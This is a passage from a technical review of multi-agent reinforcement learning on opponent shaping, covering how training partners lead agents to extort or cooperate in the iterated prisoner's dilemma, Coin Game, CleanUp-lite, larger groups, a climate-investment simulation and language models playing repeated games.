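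Once training ends and the agent's weights are fixed, a LOLA-trained policy only needs to see past moves, but it no longer accounts for the co-player's learning, beyond any reciprocity it has already learned. Shaper and COALA-PG agents can still use memory to adapt how they shape their co-players. In the table, "learning co-players" means co-players that the developer can restart at will.

| Method | What it must know in training | What it must know in use |
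|---|---|---|
| LOLA, SOS, COLA, POLA | The co-player's policy or a model of it, its payoffs and an assumed learning rule | Past moves |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | The co-player's moves and rewards | Past moves |
| M-FOS in matrix games | Learning co-players and their parameters after each inner episode | The co-player's parameters after each inner episode |
| M-FOS in larger games | Learning co-players, when they update and which games they learn from | Play in the current and the last inner episode |
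| Meta-Value Learning | Both players' parameters | Both players' parameters |
| Good Shepherd | Learning co-players | At most the last round |
| Shaper | Learning co-players | Play in all inner episodes so far |
| COALA-PG | Learning co-players, when they update and which games they learn from | Play in all inner episodes so far |

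## Choosing training partners

COALA-PG agents that trained only against naive learners became extorters. Agents with the same gradient and network can also learn to cooperate with each other or to defect, depending on which other agents are in the training pool.

### One rule, different partners

Meulemans and colleagues first studied the effect of training partners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with memory-one policies and exact gradients, over 32 random seeds. Their agents could follow two gradients, one from the meta-game against naive learners with random starting policies and one from play against another learning-aware agent. Changing the weight of each gradient changes the training partners without changing the rest of the set-up.

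| Training partners | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Naive learners only | To extort them |
| Naive learners at first, then another extorter | To cooperate with each other |
| Naive learners and another learning-aware agent throughout | To cooperate with each other |
| Another learning-aware agent only | To defect |

The last result follows from the set-up. A memory-one agent keeps the same policy for the whole meta-episode, so two such agents repeat the same game without either observing the other learn. The gradient of the meta-game then reduces to the naive gradient, so training only learning-aware agents together is equivalent here to training a pair of naive learners. They end up defecting because, as the first section explains, few randomly initialised co-players reciprocate enough to make cooperation more rewarding than defection.

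### How extortion turns into cooperation

Two extorters look like poor partners for each other. The extorter from the first section holds its own payoff at three times its co-player's, and two copies of it each earn 0. They eventually defect in the same round, and because neither cooperates after mutual defection, they keep defecting.

Suppose the first agent now changes its policy while the second keeps its own. The second agent's payoff is still three times the first's, so the first gets a quarter of the joint payoff. On the 1/-1/2/0 scale, the joint payoff is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Any change that gets the pair out of permanent mutual defection therefore raises the first agent's payoff.

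The smallest such change is to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection. These are the long-run averages if an agent does so with probability 0.1:

| Who gives way | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The first agent gains by giving way, even though the second gains three times as much. The second agent also faces an extorter, so it has the same reason to give way. But once the first agent has changed, the second gains only about 0.01 by following, because a co-player that sometimes cooperates after mutual defection punishes defection less. The arithmetic explains why two extorters leave mutual defection, but only the experiment shows that they go on to cooperate.

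Neither agent needs a shaping gradient at this stage. The naive gradient favours cooperation if the co-player returns more than half a cooperative move for each one it receives. Random policies return nothing on average, but this extorter returns 5/7 of a move. The two agents in the experiment followed the naive gradient against each other, and it led them to cooperate because training against naive learners had already made both reciprocal.

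This also explains an earlier success. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents on a curriculum that started with naive co-players and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports scores for M-FOS with and without that curriculum, on a scale where 0 is the worst method in its IPD self-play comparison and 1 is the best. M-FOS scored 0.005 after training only against naive learners and 1.028 after the curriculum, which the paper scored separately from the other methods. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from play against an exact copy and the second from play between two learners that had trained together, but they differ by slightly more than the worst and best methods in the main comparison do.

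### Training against both at once

In a mixed pool, games against naive learners push an agent towards extortion, and games against other learning-aware agents push it from extortion towards cooperation. The agent doesn't go through these stages in a fixed order.

Meulemans and colleagues checked whether agents that always defect would keep defecting in the mixed pool. They found that the gradient for such agents is zero for every probability of cooperating except the one after DC, when the agent has defected and the co-player has cooperated. Cooperating after DC rewards a naive learner for having cooperated, so the learner will cooperate more after its next update. Mutual unconditional defection is therefore not an equilibrium of the mixed pool, although it is an equilibrium of the game itself.

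In a further experiment over eight seeds, the agents started with only a 1% probability of cooperating in every situation. They soon learned to shape naive learners. Cooperating with each other took longer, because shaping naive learners gives an agent no reason to cooperate on the first move. That reason appeared only after the other learning-aware agent began to reciprocate, and the pair then quickly shifted to cooperation.

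Agents that started with tit-for-tat did not keep it either. Over another eight seeds, they moved to policies that shape naive learners faster, though they still cooperated fully with each other. An agent from a mixed pool thus learns to cooperate with partners who reciprocate and to exploit partners who are still learning.

### The mixed pool with sampled play

Meulemans and colleagues then repeated the test with COALA-PG and recurrent networks that remember the whole meta-episode. The pool held four learning-aware agents and ten sets of starting parameters for naive learners. Each co-player was naive with probability 0.75, and otherwise one of the other three learning-aware agents. The agents did not know which they were facing and had to infer it from play. (The training program did know, since it uses a different gradient for each kind of co-player.)

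Over five seeds, the COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. When the researchers removed the naive learners, the remaining agents failed to cooperate. This result is stronger than the corresponding result with exact gradients because these agents had enough memory to adapt to each other during a meta-episode.

Training in the mixed pool did not lead to cooperation without a suitable gradient. Agents that used M-FOS's gradient or the per-game gradient ended up defecting, presumably because both gradients give too little weight to the gain from shaping naive learners, so the agents never learn to reciprocate.

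M-FOS agents that defect among themselves can still learn to cooperate with a partner that reciprocates. In another run, COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained against each other and against naive learners, but not against agents of their own type. They averaged 0.850 and 0.853 per round, where full cooperation gives 1.

### How far ahead LOLA should look

LOLA agents train only against each other, yet they often cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the naive learner that each LOLA agent simulates, which starts with the actual co-player's current parameters. After a small update, the simulated learner still plays much like the co-player, so the LOLA gradient includes the benefits of both shaping a learner and cooperating with another reciprocal agent. After many updates, the simulated learner plays quite differently from the co-player. The gradient then prepares the agent for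 a learner it has already shaped, and extortion works well against such a learner.

They tested this with exact gradients on the DiCE version of LOLA, with 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 look-ahead steps and 64 seeds. Agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but those that looked many steps ahead got low payoffs. To check whether these agents had learned to defect, the researchers fixed a policy trained with 20 steps and let a new naive learner adapt to it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the policy was extortionate, and the low payoffs came from two agents each trying to extort the other.

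If LOLA with many steps lacks the incentive to cooperate with the actual co-player, adding the naive gradient should restore it, and doing so did improve the results. The researchers weighted the naive gradient 0.25 for three steps, 0.4 for ten and 0.6 for twenty, with LOLA's gradient making up the rest. The naive gradient leads extorters to cooperate, although it leads random policies to defect.

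A developer who uses LOLA can therefore end up with agents that defect because they assume too small a co-player step (see the section on LOLA), or with agents that reciprocate but demand too much because they look too far ahead.

### Replacing learners with varied fixed partners

Training against naive learners takes a lot of compute because the developer has to simulate their learning again in every meta-episode. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with fixed policies.

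Their learning agents were recurrent networks that read the whole history of a 100-round IPD. They played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one policy, with each of its five probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As in the COALA-PG experiment, the agents did not know whom they were facing. There were no meta-episodes, and all the learning agents were naive learners, each updating its weights as if its co-players were part of a fixed environment.

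An agent does best by defecting against a fixed policy that ignores its moves and by cooperating with tit-for-tat. To do well against all the fixed policies, it has to work out during the game how its co-player responds, and then adapt. This is in-context learning, because the agent's behaviour changes as the history grows while its weights stay the same.

A co-player can shape an agent that adapts within an episode. If the co-player rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the agent will start to cooperate before the episode ends. The co-player therefore benefits within the same episode, and an ordinary policy gradient takes that benefit into account. With naive learners, the benefit comes only in later episodes, which is why COALA-PG needs meta-episodes.

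### Two ways to train the agents

Weis and colleagues trained their agents with two methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The network also learns to predict the value V(x), the return it can expect after a history x. When a move brings the reward r and extends the history to x′, the advantage of the move is basically

r + γV(x′) - V(x)

A2C makes moves with a positive advantage more probable and moves with a negative advantage less probable.

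Their other method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is new. Its network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves, the co-player's moves and the rewards. The agent then chooses its moves with the probabilities

π(a | x) = p(a | x) · exp(β Q̂(x, a)) / Z

Here p(a | x) is the network's prediction of the agent's own next move, and Q̂(x, a) is the estimated return after move a. The number β sets how strongly the estimate influences the choice, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training proceeds as follows:

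1. The network learns to predict 200,000 games between random memory-one policies.
2. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each possible move, and averages the simulated rewards to get Q̂.
3. The agents play 20,000 games with the improved probabilities.
4. A network with fresh weights learns to predict all the games collected so far, and the process returns to the second step, for 30 phases in total.

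With β at 0.01, each phase changes the policy only slightly. If the network predicts that the agent will cooperate with probability 0.5, and cooperating has an estimated return 10 higher than defecting, the agent cooperates with probability 0.525. The next network learns from these games and predicts slightly more cooperation. If each network reproduced the improved policy exactly and the estimated returns stayed the same, the probability would reach about 0.95 after 30 phases. The actual change is slower because the training data still contain the older games.

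PPI can discover shaping because the simulated rounds include the co-player's predicted reactions. If the network has learned that co-players tend to cooperate more after the agent punishes a defection, Q̂ includes the gain from that added cooperation.

### Testing the mechanism step by step

Across ten seeds, agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other in the mixed pool. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the set-up at a time, and in both cases the agents ended in mutual defection.

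In one test, each agent received its opponent's identity at the start of the game, given as the full set of probabilities for a fixed policy or a row of zeros for another learning agent. The agents could then learn a separate reply to each fixed policy without having to infer whom they were facing. What they learned from the fixed policies no longer helped them against other learning agents, so those games were played between two naive learners.

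In the other test, the agents trained only against another learning agent. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the initial games between memory-one policies with sequences of random moves, so the PPI result doesn't separate the effect of the pool from that of the initial data. The A2C agents, which have no such initial data, also ended up defecting.

These tests show that varied, unidentified partners matter, but not that extortion is the reason. To test that part of the explanation, Weis and colleagues built up the process in three steps with PPI:

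1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one policies. When it then met particular fixed strategies, it found the best reply to each of them during the game.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They took two extorters from the second step and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game as well as over the course of training.

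The extortion in the second step was mild. The PPI extorter averaged about 0.9 per round, more than its victim but slightly less than the 1 it would have got from full mutual cooperation. An A2C extorter averaged about 1.25 against its own frozen victim. It played in an irregular pattern, which Weis and colleagues interpret as a complex strategy tailored to that opponent rather than ordinary extortion.

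The third step was less reliable with A2C. Over five seeds, the pairs of extorters at first became more cooperative, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. This did not happen to the A2C agents in the mixed pool, possibly because their games against fixed policies kept them practised in adapting to a co-player.

The three steps show that extortion can lead to cooperation when each stage is set up separately. It is harder to establish whether the same thing happens in the mixed pool, where the best evidence is a snapshot of the agents partway through training. At the start of a game, they tried to extort their co-player. If the co-player was another learning agent, both cooperated more as the game went on. The agents mostly defected once they recognised a fixed policy that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

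### Learning partners or varied partners

| | COALA-PG pool | Weis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partners besides other agents in training | Naive learners, 75% of co-players | Random fixed policies, 50% of games |
| How an agent's co-players adapt | Naive learners update their weights between inner episodes | Learning agents adapt from memory during the game |
| Length of play with one co-player | 20 inner episodes of 10 rounds | One game of 100 rounds |
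| Gradient | COALA-PG against naive learners, ordinary otherwise | Ordinary A2C, or PPI |
| Without these partners | No cooperation | Mutual defection |
| Random seeds | 5 | 10 |

The COALA-PG experiment can't show whether an agent needs partners that learn or only partners that differ from one another, because its naive learners started from ten different sets of parameters and also kept learning throughout the meta-episode. The agents therefore also had to infer which learner they were facing.

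The other experiments separate the two ingredients. In the exact-gradient analysis, the agents had memory-one policies and could not adapt to different partners during play, so cooperation depended on partners that learn. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, the additional partners never learned, and agents with enough memory still came to cooperate. Either ingredient can therefore be enough in the IPD, if the agents can use it. Fixed policies are simpler for a developer because the training program doesn't have to simulate co-players' updates or track when they happen.

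Wolfe and Plotkin found a third way for a varied population to reach cooperation, with no learning-aware agents, no memory beyond the co-player's last move and no fixed partners. All 2,500 agents were naive learners, with learning rates ranging from 0.01 to 0.39. As in the population with equal rates, all the agents first stopped cooperating after a defection. But the slow learners still had much of the reciprocity that some of them had started with by chance, which was enough to make cooperation more rewarding for the others. The population then moved to tit-for-tat and later to a more generous version, which always returns cooperation and also cooperates after about half of all defections. Like extorters in a mixed pool, the slow learners stayed reciprocal long enough for their co-players' gradients to turn towards cooperation.

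### What the pool's make-up leaves uncertain

Neither Meulemans and colleagues nor Weis and colleagues report how the result changes with the proportions of the training pool. In the sampled IPD, Meulemans and colleagues used pools with 0%, 75%, or 100% naive learners, and Weis and colleagues used pools with 0%, 50%, or 100% fixed policies.

A rough calculation suggests that the proportion of naive learners matters for agents that can't tell their partners apart. Suppose an agent must choose between tit-for-tat and the extorter above, every naive learner ends up cooperating fully with either, and all learning-aware partners play tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat then earns 1 from everyone. The extorter earns 9/7 from naive learners and 0 from the rest, so it does better once naive learners make up more than 7/9 of the pool, or about 78%. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to shape a learner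 and all the policies between these two. An agent with a long memory can avoid this choice by extorting some partners and cooperating with others, as the COALA-PG agents did.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* presents DUOS, a method that learns a rule for changing an agent's policy after each match. The rule was initially trained with another mix of partners: 40% copies of itself, 40% naive learners, 10% partners that almost always cooperate, and 10% partners that almost always defect. By the end of a series of matches, a naive learner cooperated with a DUOS agent in 92.9% of rounds, while the DUOS agent cooperated in only 16.4%. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, and agents from separate training runs did similarly well.

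In games between copies, the training objective credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs. This gave them a shared goal, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what self-interested agents would learn from the same mix, even though the result resembles the earlier mixed-pool one. The shared credit probably also explains why a variant trained only against copies of itself learned to cooperate.

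Payoffs should also matter. All the mixed-pool IPD results of Meulemans and colleagues and Weis and colleagues use payoffs of 1/-1/2/0, so cooperating gives the other player twice what the cooperator gives up. Cooperation is then worthwhile if the co-player's probability of cooperating is at least 0.5 higher after cooperation than after defection. One in eight random policies that react only to the other player's last move meets this threshold. If cooperating gave the other player only 1.25 times what the cooperator gives up, the threshold would be 0.8, and only one in fifty of these policies would meet it. An agent would then have far fewer chances to learn when cooperation is worthwhile.

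The fixed length of the games could also become a problem. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because their small networks treat a game of that length much like an open-ended one. A larger network might learn to recognise the last rounds and defect in them, which would give its co-player a reason to defect earlier.

The theory behind PPI does not guarantee cooperation either. Weis and colleagues define a predictive equilibrium as a state in which each agent's network is the best available predictor of the games that the agents' own policies produce. They proved that, under certain continuity assumptions, at least a local equilibrium always exists, where no small change to the weights would improve the predictions. But even a network that predicts those games perfectly can be wrong about what would follow moves the agent never makes. For example, two agents that always defect could both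 keep wrongly predicting that cooperation would bring no benefit, because neither ever tries it.

Both mixed-pool results also need confirmation from other groups, and one attempt to reproduce mixed-pool training has failed (see the section on checking claims of cooperation). Weis and colleagues tested their method only in the IPD, where five random numbers per partner are enough to produce a varied set, including some partners that reciprocate. In a larger game, a policy with random parameters would mostly move about aimlessly, so a developer would have to find or train partners that differ in how they respond to cooperation.

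## Moving to grid worlds and larger groups

In the IPD, an agent cooperates by making a single move, and the return of a memory-one policy has an exact formula. In a grid world, cooperating or defecting takes a series of coordinated moves. A neural network chooses those moves, and the agent can only estimate its return from sampled play. The agent must also learn how to collect rewards before it can learn when to leave some of them to its co-player. Punishment is also harder because, as Aghajohari and colleagues point out, an agent may need several steps to retaliate for one lost coin, and random exploration seldom produces the right sequence on a large grid.

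### The rules of the Coin Game

The most common test is the Coin Game, in which naive learners took every coin in the earlier experiments. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* uses a version where a red and a blue agent move around a 3 by 3 grid that always holds one coin. After an agent collects the coin, a new one appears in the other colour. An agent earns 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

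An agent cooperates by picking up only coins of its own colour. An example with one red and one blue coin shows why this is a social dilemma, assuming each agent gets half of the coins that both want. If both agents cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cooperates, the other averages 1.5, because it collects its own coin and, half the time, the cooperator's. The cooperator averages -0.5, because it earns 1 half the time and loses 2 when the other agent takes its coin. If both take everything, each averages 0.

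Duque and colleagues give the penalty as 3 instead of 2, which changes two of the four payoffs:

| Penalty | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | -0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | -1 | 1.5 | -0.5 |

Scores against defectors are therefore not comparable between the two versions. In both, cooperation benefits the co-player more, relative to what the cooperator gives up, than in the 1/-1/2/0 prisoner's dilemma. The co-player gains three times what the cooperator gives up when the penalty is 2, and four times when it is 3.

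Papers usually report the average reward per step. The grid wraps around at the edges, so a new coin is one or two steps away, 1.5 on average. Two cooperators thus collect a coin about every 1.5 steps and take turns, so each earns about 1/3 per step, the maximum for full cooperation.

A high score between two trained agents does not show that they reciprocate. Two agents that never take each other's coins, even in retaliation, also earn 1/3, but any defector can exploit them. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* and Aghajohari and colleagues therefore also tested their agents against a fixed program that goes for every coin. A reciprocal agent stops cooperating with this program and scores close to 0.

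### Results in the Coin Game

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* trained recurrent networks in games of 50 steps. POLA agents scored close to the cooperative maximum with each other and close to 0 against the constant defector. When they had to fit models of each other, they cooperated slightly less. LOLA agents soon learned to take every coin, after which their training became very unstable. Seven other look-ahead step sizes gave similar results.

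This seems to contradict Foerster and colleagues, whose LOLA agents took mostly coins of their own colour. But the original program had errors, such as always giving the coin to the red agent when both agents reached it together. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* calls the original results irreproducible for this reason. In that paper's program, both agents collect the coin when they reach it together. The paper also used the DiCE version of LOLA, shorter games and a different, larger network, so the failure could have several causes.

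Aghajohari and colleagues then trained ten seeds each of LOQA, POLA and M-FOS and tested them against one another and against fixed strategies. An agent that always cooperates scored 0.35 against itself.

| Method | With its own kind | Against a constant defector | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Mostly defected | Defected, with unstable training | *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* |
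| POLA | Close to 1/3 | -0.03 | *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (first score), Aghajohari and colleagues (second) |
| LOQA | 0.3 | -0.05 | Aghajohari and colleagues |
| Advantage Alignment | Similar to LOQA | Similar to LOQA | Duque and colleagues |

LOQA and POLA have close scores on the small grid, so LOQA's main advantage there is its shorter training time. Advantage Alignment agents had not learned to recognise a co-player that never retaliates, so they cooperated with a program that always cooperates, even though taking its coins would have earned them more.

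The methods differ more clearly on larger grids. Aghajohari and colleagues ran three seeds of each method on grids up to 7 by 7 and set thresholds for two scores, one for play between trained agents and one for play against a constant defector. An agent that always defects misses the first threshold, and one that always cooperates misses the second. All LOQA runs passed the strictest thresholds on grids up to 6 by 6, and two of three passed at 7 by 7. No POLA or M-FOS run passed them on any grid larger than 3 by 3.

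However, even the strictest thresholds don't require full cooperation. To compare grids of different sizes, Aghajohari and colleagues multiplied each score by the longest possible distance to a coin, which is 2 on the smallest grid. On that grid, an agent passes if it scores 0.1 per step against another agent of the same kind, less than a third of the cooperative maximum. They also gave LOQA a larger batch for these experiments but kept the published settings of POLA and M-FOS for every grid size, so better settings might have improved those two.

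A biased policy gradient may also have hurt M-FOS. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Lu and colleagues used one in the Coin Game. Aghajohari and colleagues did not include Shaper in their comparison, so its ability to shape naive learners can't be compared with these scores. The section on checking claims of cooperation covers a 2026 Coin Game tournament.

The LOQA paper gives two discount factors for the Coin Game, 0.7 in the main text and 0.96 in the appendix. The difference matters for reproducing its results because a reward ten steps ahead keeps 66% of its value at 0.96 and only 3% at 0.7.

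### Cleaning a river together

Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG on CleanUp-lite, a two-player simplification of a game from Melting Pot, a suite of environments for testing groups of learning agents. Cooperating in CleanUp-lite requires work, whereas an agent in the Coin Game can cooperate by leaving a coin alone.

The grid has 5 by 4 cells, with a river along one side and an orchard along the other. A new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35 per step, as long as there is room. A new apple appears in the orchard with probability

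1 - min(1, P/3)

where P is the number of dirty cells. No apples grow if three or more cells are dirty, which is also how each game begins. An agent removes dirt by walking onto it, for no reward, and earns 1 for each apple it walks onto. It can also try to freeze the other agent, which works with probability 0.9 at a distance of up to two cells and lasts five steps.

Each agent would prefer that the other clean the river, since both can pick the apples that grow as a result. Freezing the other agent leaves more apples for the attacker, but a frozen agent can't clean. About 22 patches of dirt appear over a 64-step game if the river has room for them, so the agents have to keep returning to clean it.

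Meulemans and colleagues first trained COALA-PG agents only against naive learners, with five random seeds. They earned more than agents trained with M-FOS's gradient or the per-game gradient, and the naive learners froze them less often. The naive learners did more of the cleaning, but the two players' cleaning times differed less than with the other methods. The river was cleaner and more apples grew.

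The naive learners also earned more when paired with COALA-PG agents than with agents from the other methods. The COALA-PG agents exploited them, but the cleaner river produced enough extra apples to leave both players better off. When total output depends on joint work, a shaper has a reason to keep its co-player productive.

In a second experiment, three COALA-PG agents trained in a pool where three quarters of the co-players were naive. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they earned more than agents trained with the other methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less. The freezing rate fell during training and ended lower than in the experiment with naive learners alone. Meulemans and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents taught each other to stop freezing one another. The two experiments also differed in optimiser, meta-episode length and the naive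 learners' starting point, so other explanations are possible.

These measures describe how the agents behave with trained partners, so they don't show whether a COALA-PG agent would stop cleaning for a partner that never cleans. The Coin Game test with a constant defector addresses that kind of question. Meulemans and colleagues report the test without naive learners only for the IPD, so it is not known whether cooperation in CleanUp-lite depends on the mixed pool.

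### Slow learners and long histories

A naive learner that starts from scratch in CleanUp-lite first has to learn to find apples, which may take far more inner episodes than a meta-episode can hold. Until it has some competence, a shaper has little to influence. In the mixed pool, Meulemans and colleagues solved this by starting each naive learner as a copy of a current COALA-PG agent, which was possible because both kinds of agent used the same network. The copy could already play well, but like any other naive learner, it saw only the current inner episode and updated after each one.

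The change also affects what the experiment tests. The copies start from a learning-aware agent's parameters, like the learners that LOLA simulates, and five inner episodes allow only four updates that the agent can still exploit. The copies probably still behave much like the other COALA-PG agents, so playing against them may itself encourage cooperation, as a short look-ahead does in LOLA.

A COALA-PG agent also has to process a longer history. The experiment with only naive learners used 100 inner episodes of 64 steps, or 6,400 steps in total, compared with 200 in the IPD. Meulemans and colleagues again used a Hawk network to keep the computation manageable. In the mixed pool, starting from capable learners allowed them to cut the history to 320 steps.

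Even with both measures, training took a lot of computation. The published settings imply that each COALA-PG agent played about 315 billion steps in either experiment, roughly 250 times as many as in the IPD. CleanUp-lite has only 20 cells and two players, so the approach would need much more efficient training or far more computing power to work in environments of realistic size.

### One shaper in a larger group

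With more players, an agent has less influence over each co-player. Souly and colleagues studied this in repeated games with three to five players, using Shaper and LOLA. The games were:

- **The prisoner's dilemma.** Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives every other player 2.
- **Snowdrift.** One player is enough to clear the snow for everyone, and the players who shovel share a fixed cost.
- **Tragedy of the commons.** Every player gets 5 if enough players cooperate, and cooperating costs 3.
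- **Stag hunt.** A hunt succeeds if at least half of the players join. All players share the catch, but only the hunters pay for the hunt.

A single Shaper among naive learners generally raised the group's total payoff, and in most games it did so by more than LOLA. The gain shrank as the group grew, until neither method improved on a group of only naive learners. In the three-player games, Shaper earned more than its naive co-players. With more players, its results were mixed, and they were worst in the tragedy of the commons and the stag hunt.

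A calculation for the prisoner's dilemma suggests why the gain shrinks. A shaper makes a single choice in each round, and that choice affects all of its co-players alike. Suppose its probability of cooperating rises by r₁ if the first co-player cooperated, by r₂ if the second did, and so on. These increases can't add up to more than 1, because a probability can't exceed 1. As in the two-player game, a co-player gains from cooperating only if its own r is above 1/2, so at most one co-player can gain. The shaper can therefore give one of its two co-players a reason to cooperate in a three-player game, but only one of four in a five-player game. More complicated policies might do better, and the co-players could start to reciprocate among themselves, but a lone shaper can't rely on either.

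The difficulty of cooperating depends on the number of cooperators required as well as the number of players. In the tragedy of the commons, a player gains from cooperating only if exactly one more cooperator is needed. Otherwise, cooperating only lowers its reward by 3. Both the four-player and five-player versions need three cooperators. If everyone chooses at random, the group reaches that number in 31% of rounds with four players and 50% with five, so the larger group finds the good outcome more easily.

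Adding more Shapers did not always raise the total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers. It fell when Shapers formed a majority, because they exploited the few remaining naive learners too heavily. In Snowdrift, more Shapers raised the total, since only one player has to shovel and the Shapers could leave that to a naive learner. In the other two games, where most players have to cooperate, two Shapers learned to coordinate in groups of three but not in larger groups.

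Souly and colleagues trained the Shapers in fixed groups. Each group played against copies of the same naive learners, and the most successful groups determined the next generation. The Shapers in a group therefore had a long time to adapt to one another and should have found it easier to coordinate than agents from different developers would, but they still failed in the larger groups.

### Shared harvests and climate investment

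Researchers have taken Advantage Alignment further beyond two players than any other method. Duque and colleagues applied it to Commons Harvest Open, a Melting Pot game in which agents gain by harvesting a shared resource now but lose later if they overharvest it. They report state-of-the-art results, which suggests that the method works with much richer observations than a short list of past moves. Agents must show restraint to score well in this game, but that restraint doesn't have to come from reciprocity.

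*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (February 2026) applied the same method to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years of climate change. By default it has five companies and three investors. Each year, companies decide what share of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. The probability of each type of disaster in year t is

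μt / (1 + λU) + P₀

where U is the total that all companies have spent on mitigation, λ is how effective that spending is, μ sets how fast the risk grows and P₀ is the initial risk. A company pays for its own mitigation, while all companies benefit from the lower risk.

The paper first found that the original simulation was hardly a social dilemma. Even investors who cared almost only about a company's environmental and social record ended up with about the same total wealth as selfish ones. Whether there is a dilemma depends on λ, the effectiveness of mitigation. If λ is too low, mitigation isn't worthwhile even for the group, and if it is very high, selfish companies pay for mitigation anyway. The paper proved, for a simplified version with fixed investments, that the dilemma exists only between these extremes. For the experiments, it multiplied λ by 70, a factor chosen through trial runs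 of the full simulation.

In this modified game, Advantage Alignment agents reached a higher total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with an added incentive to fund responsible companies. They also spread investment more evenly across companies. They spent the least on mitigation but brought climate risk down to the same final level. The PPO agents spent too much, and Advantage Alignment did better by mitigating at the right times and sharing the cost. Selfish agents in a social dilemma would be expected to spend too little, so the result is good evidence of better coordination but weaker evidence that the method overcomes free-riding.

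The comparison with PPO also varied parameter sharing, not only the gradient. With Advantage Alignment, all companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another, while each PPO agent had its own. The setups differed because sharing helped Advantage Alignment and hurt PPO. Agents built by separate developers could not share parameters.

In another comparison, each PPO agent received the sum of everyone's rewards. These agents reached good outcomes with up to two companies and two investors but not in larger groups, while Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high in groups of up to ten agents. The paper suggests that in a large group, the summed reward gives an agent little information about the effect of its own action.

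Its explanation for the success of Advantage Alignment also raises the question of whether the agent's cooperation is reciprocal. Early in training, the agent's value estimates lag behind its improving policy, so its rewards keep exceeding them. The sum of its past advantages, which the method uses to weight co-players' gains, is therefore positive on average. With βγ = 0.9, as in the earlier example, a move that lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises a co-player's by 2 becomes attractive once the sum exceeds about 0.56. During this period, the agent values its co-players' gains whether or not they have treated it well, almost as if it shared their rewards. The effect fades once the value estimates catch up.

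This temporary bias may be useful because it can get a group past the early stage in which naive learners settle into defection. But it also means total wealth can rise before any agent has learned to reciprocate, and perhaps without any agent ever learning to. A developer could test whether a trained company reciprocates by placing it among companies that never mitigate and seeing whether it keeps paying for mitigation.

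## Training language-model agents in repeated games

The neural networks that played the Coin Game and CleanUp-lite had to learn both the game and any reciprocity from scratch. A language model has already learned from a large amount of human text, and usually from further training to follow instructions, so it may cooperate before it has played any games. A developer who then trains it with reinforcement learning also has to check whether the training preserves that cooperation.

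### How models play without training in the game

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play short repeated games. In the version published in 2025, they report that language models did well in the prisoner's dilemma family but less well in games that require coordination. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after the other player defected once. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones differ greatly from one another.

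*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma on the 3/0/5/1 scale. The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and all past moves, and used neutral labels for the two options. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

How a model responds to cooperation and defection matters more for a partner that learns. The first two columns below give Affonso's measurements of these responses. The last two roughly estimate a partner's average payoff per round over a long game if the model reacted only to the partner's last move. For example, a partner that always cooperates with Claude Opus 4.6 would average 3 · 0.928 = 2.78, and one that always defects would average 1 + 4 · 0.045 = 1.18.

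| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |

A partner already has good reason to cooperate with the first three models and has reason to defect against the last two. The calculation is rough because Affonso pooled the measured rates over several games and many partners.

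Reciprocators also differed in the final round, when nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games up to round nine, but never in the final round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the end. The newest models had only one trial per combination of game and partner, so their individual rates are imprecise.

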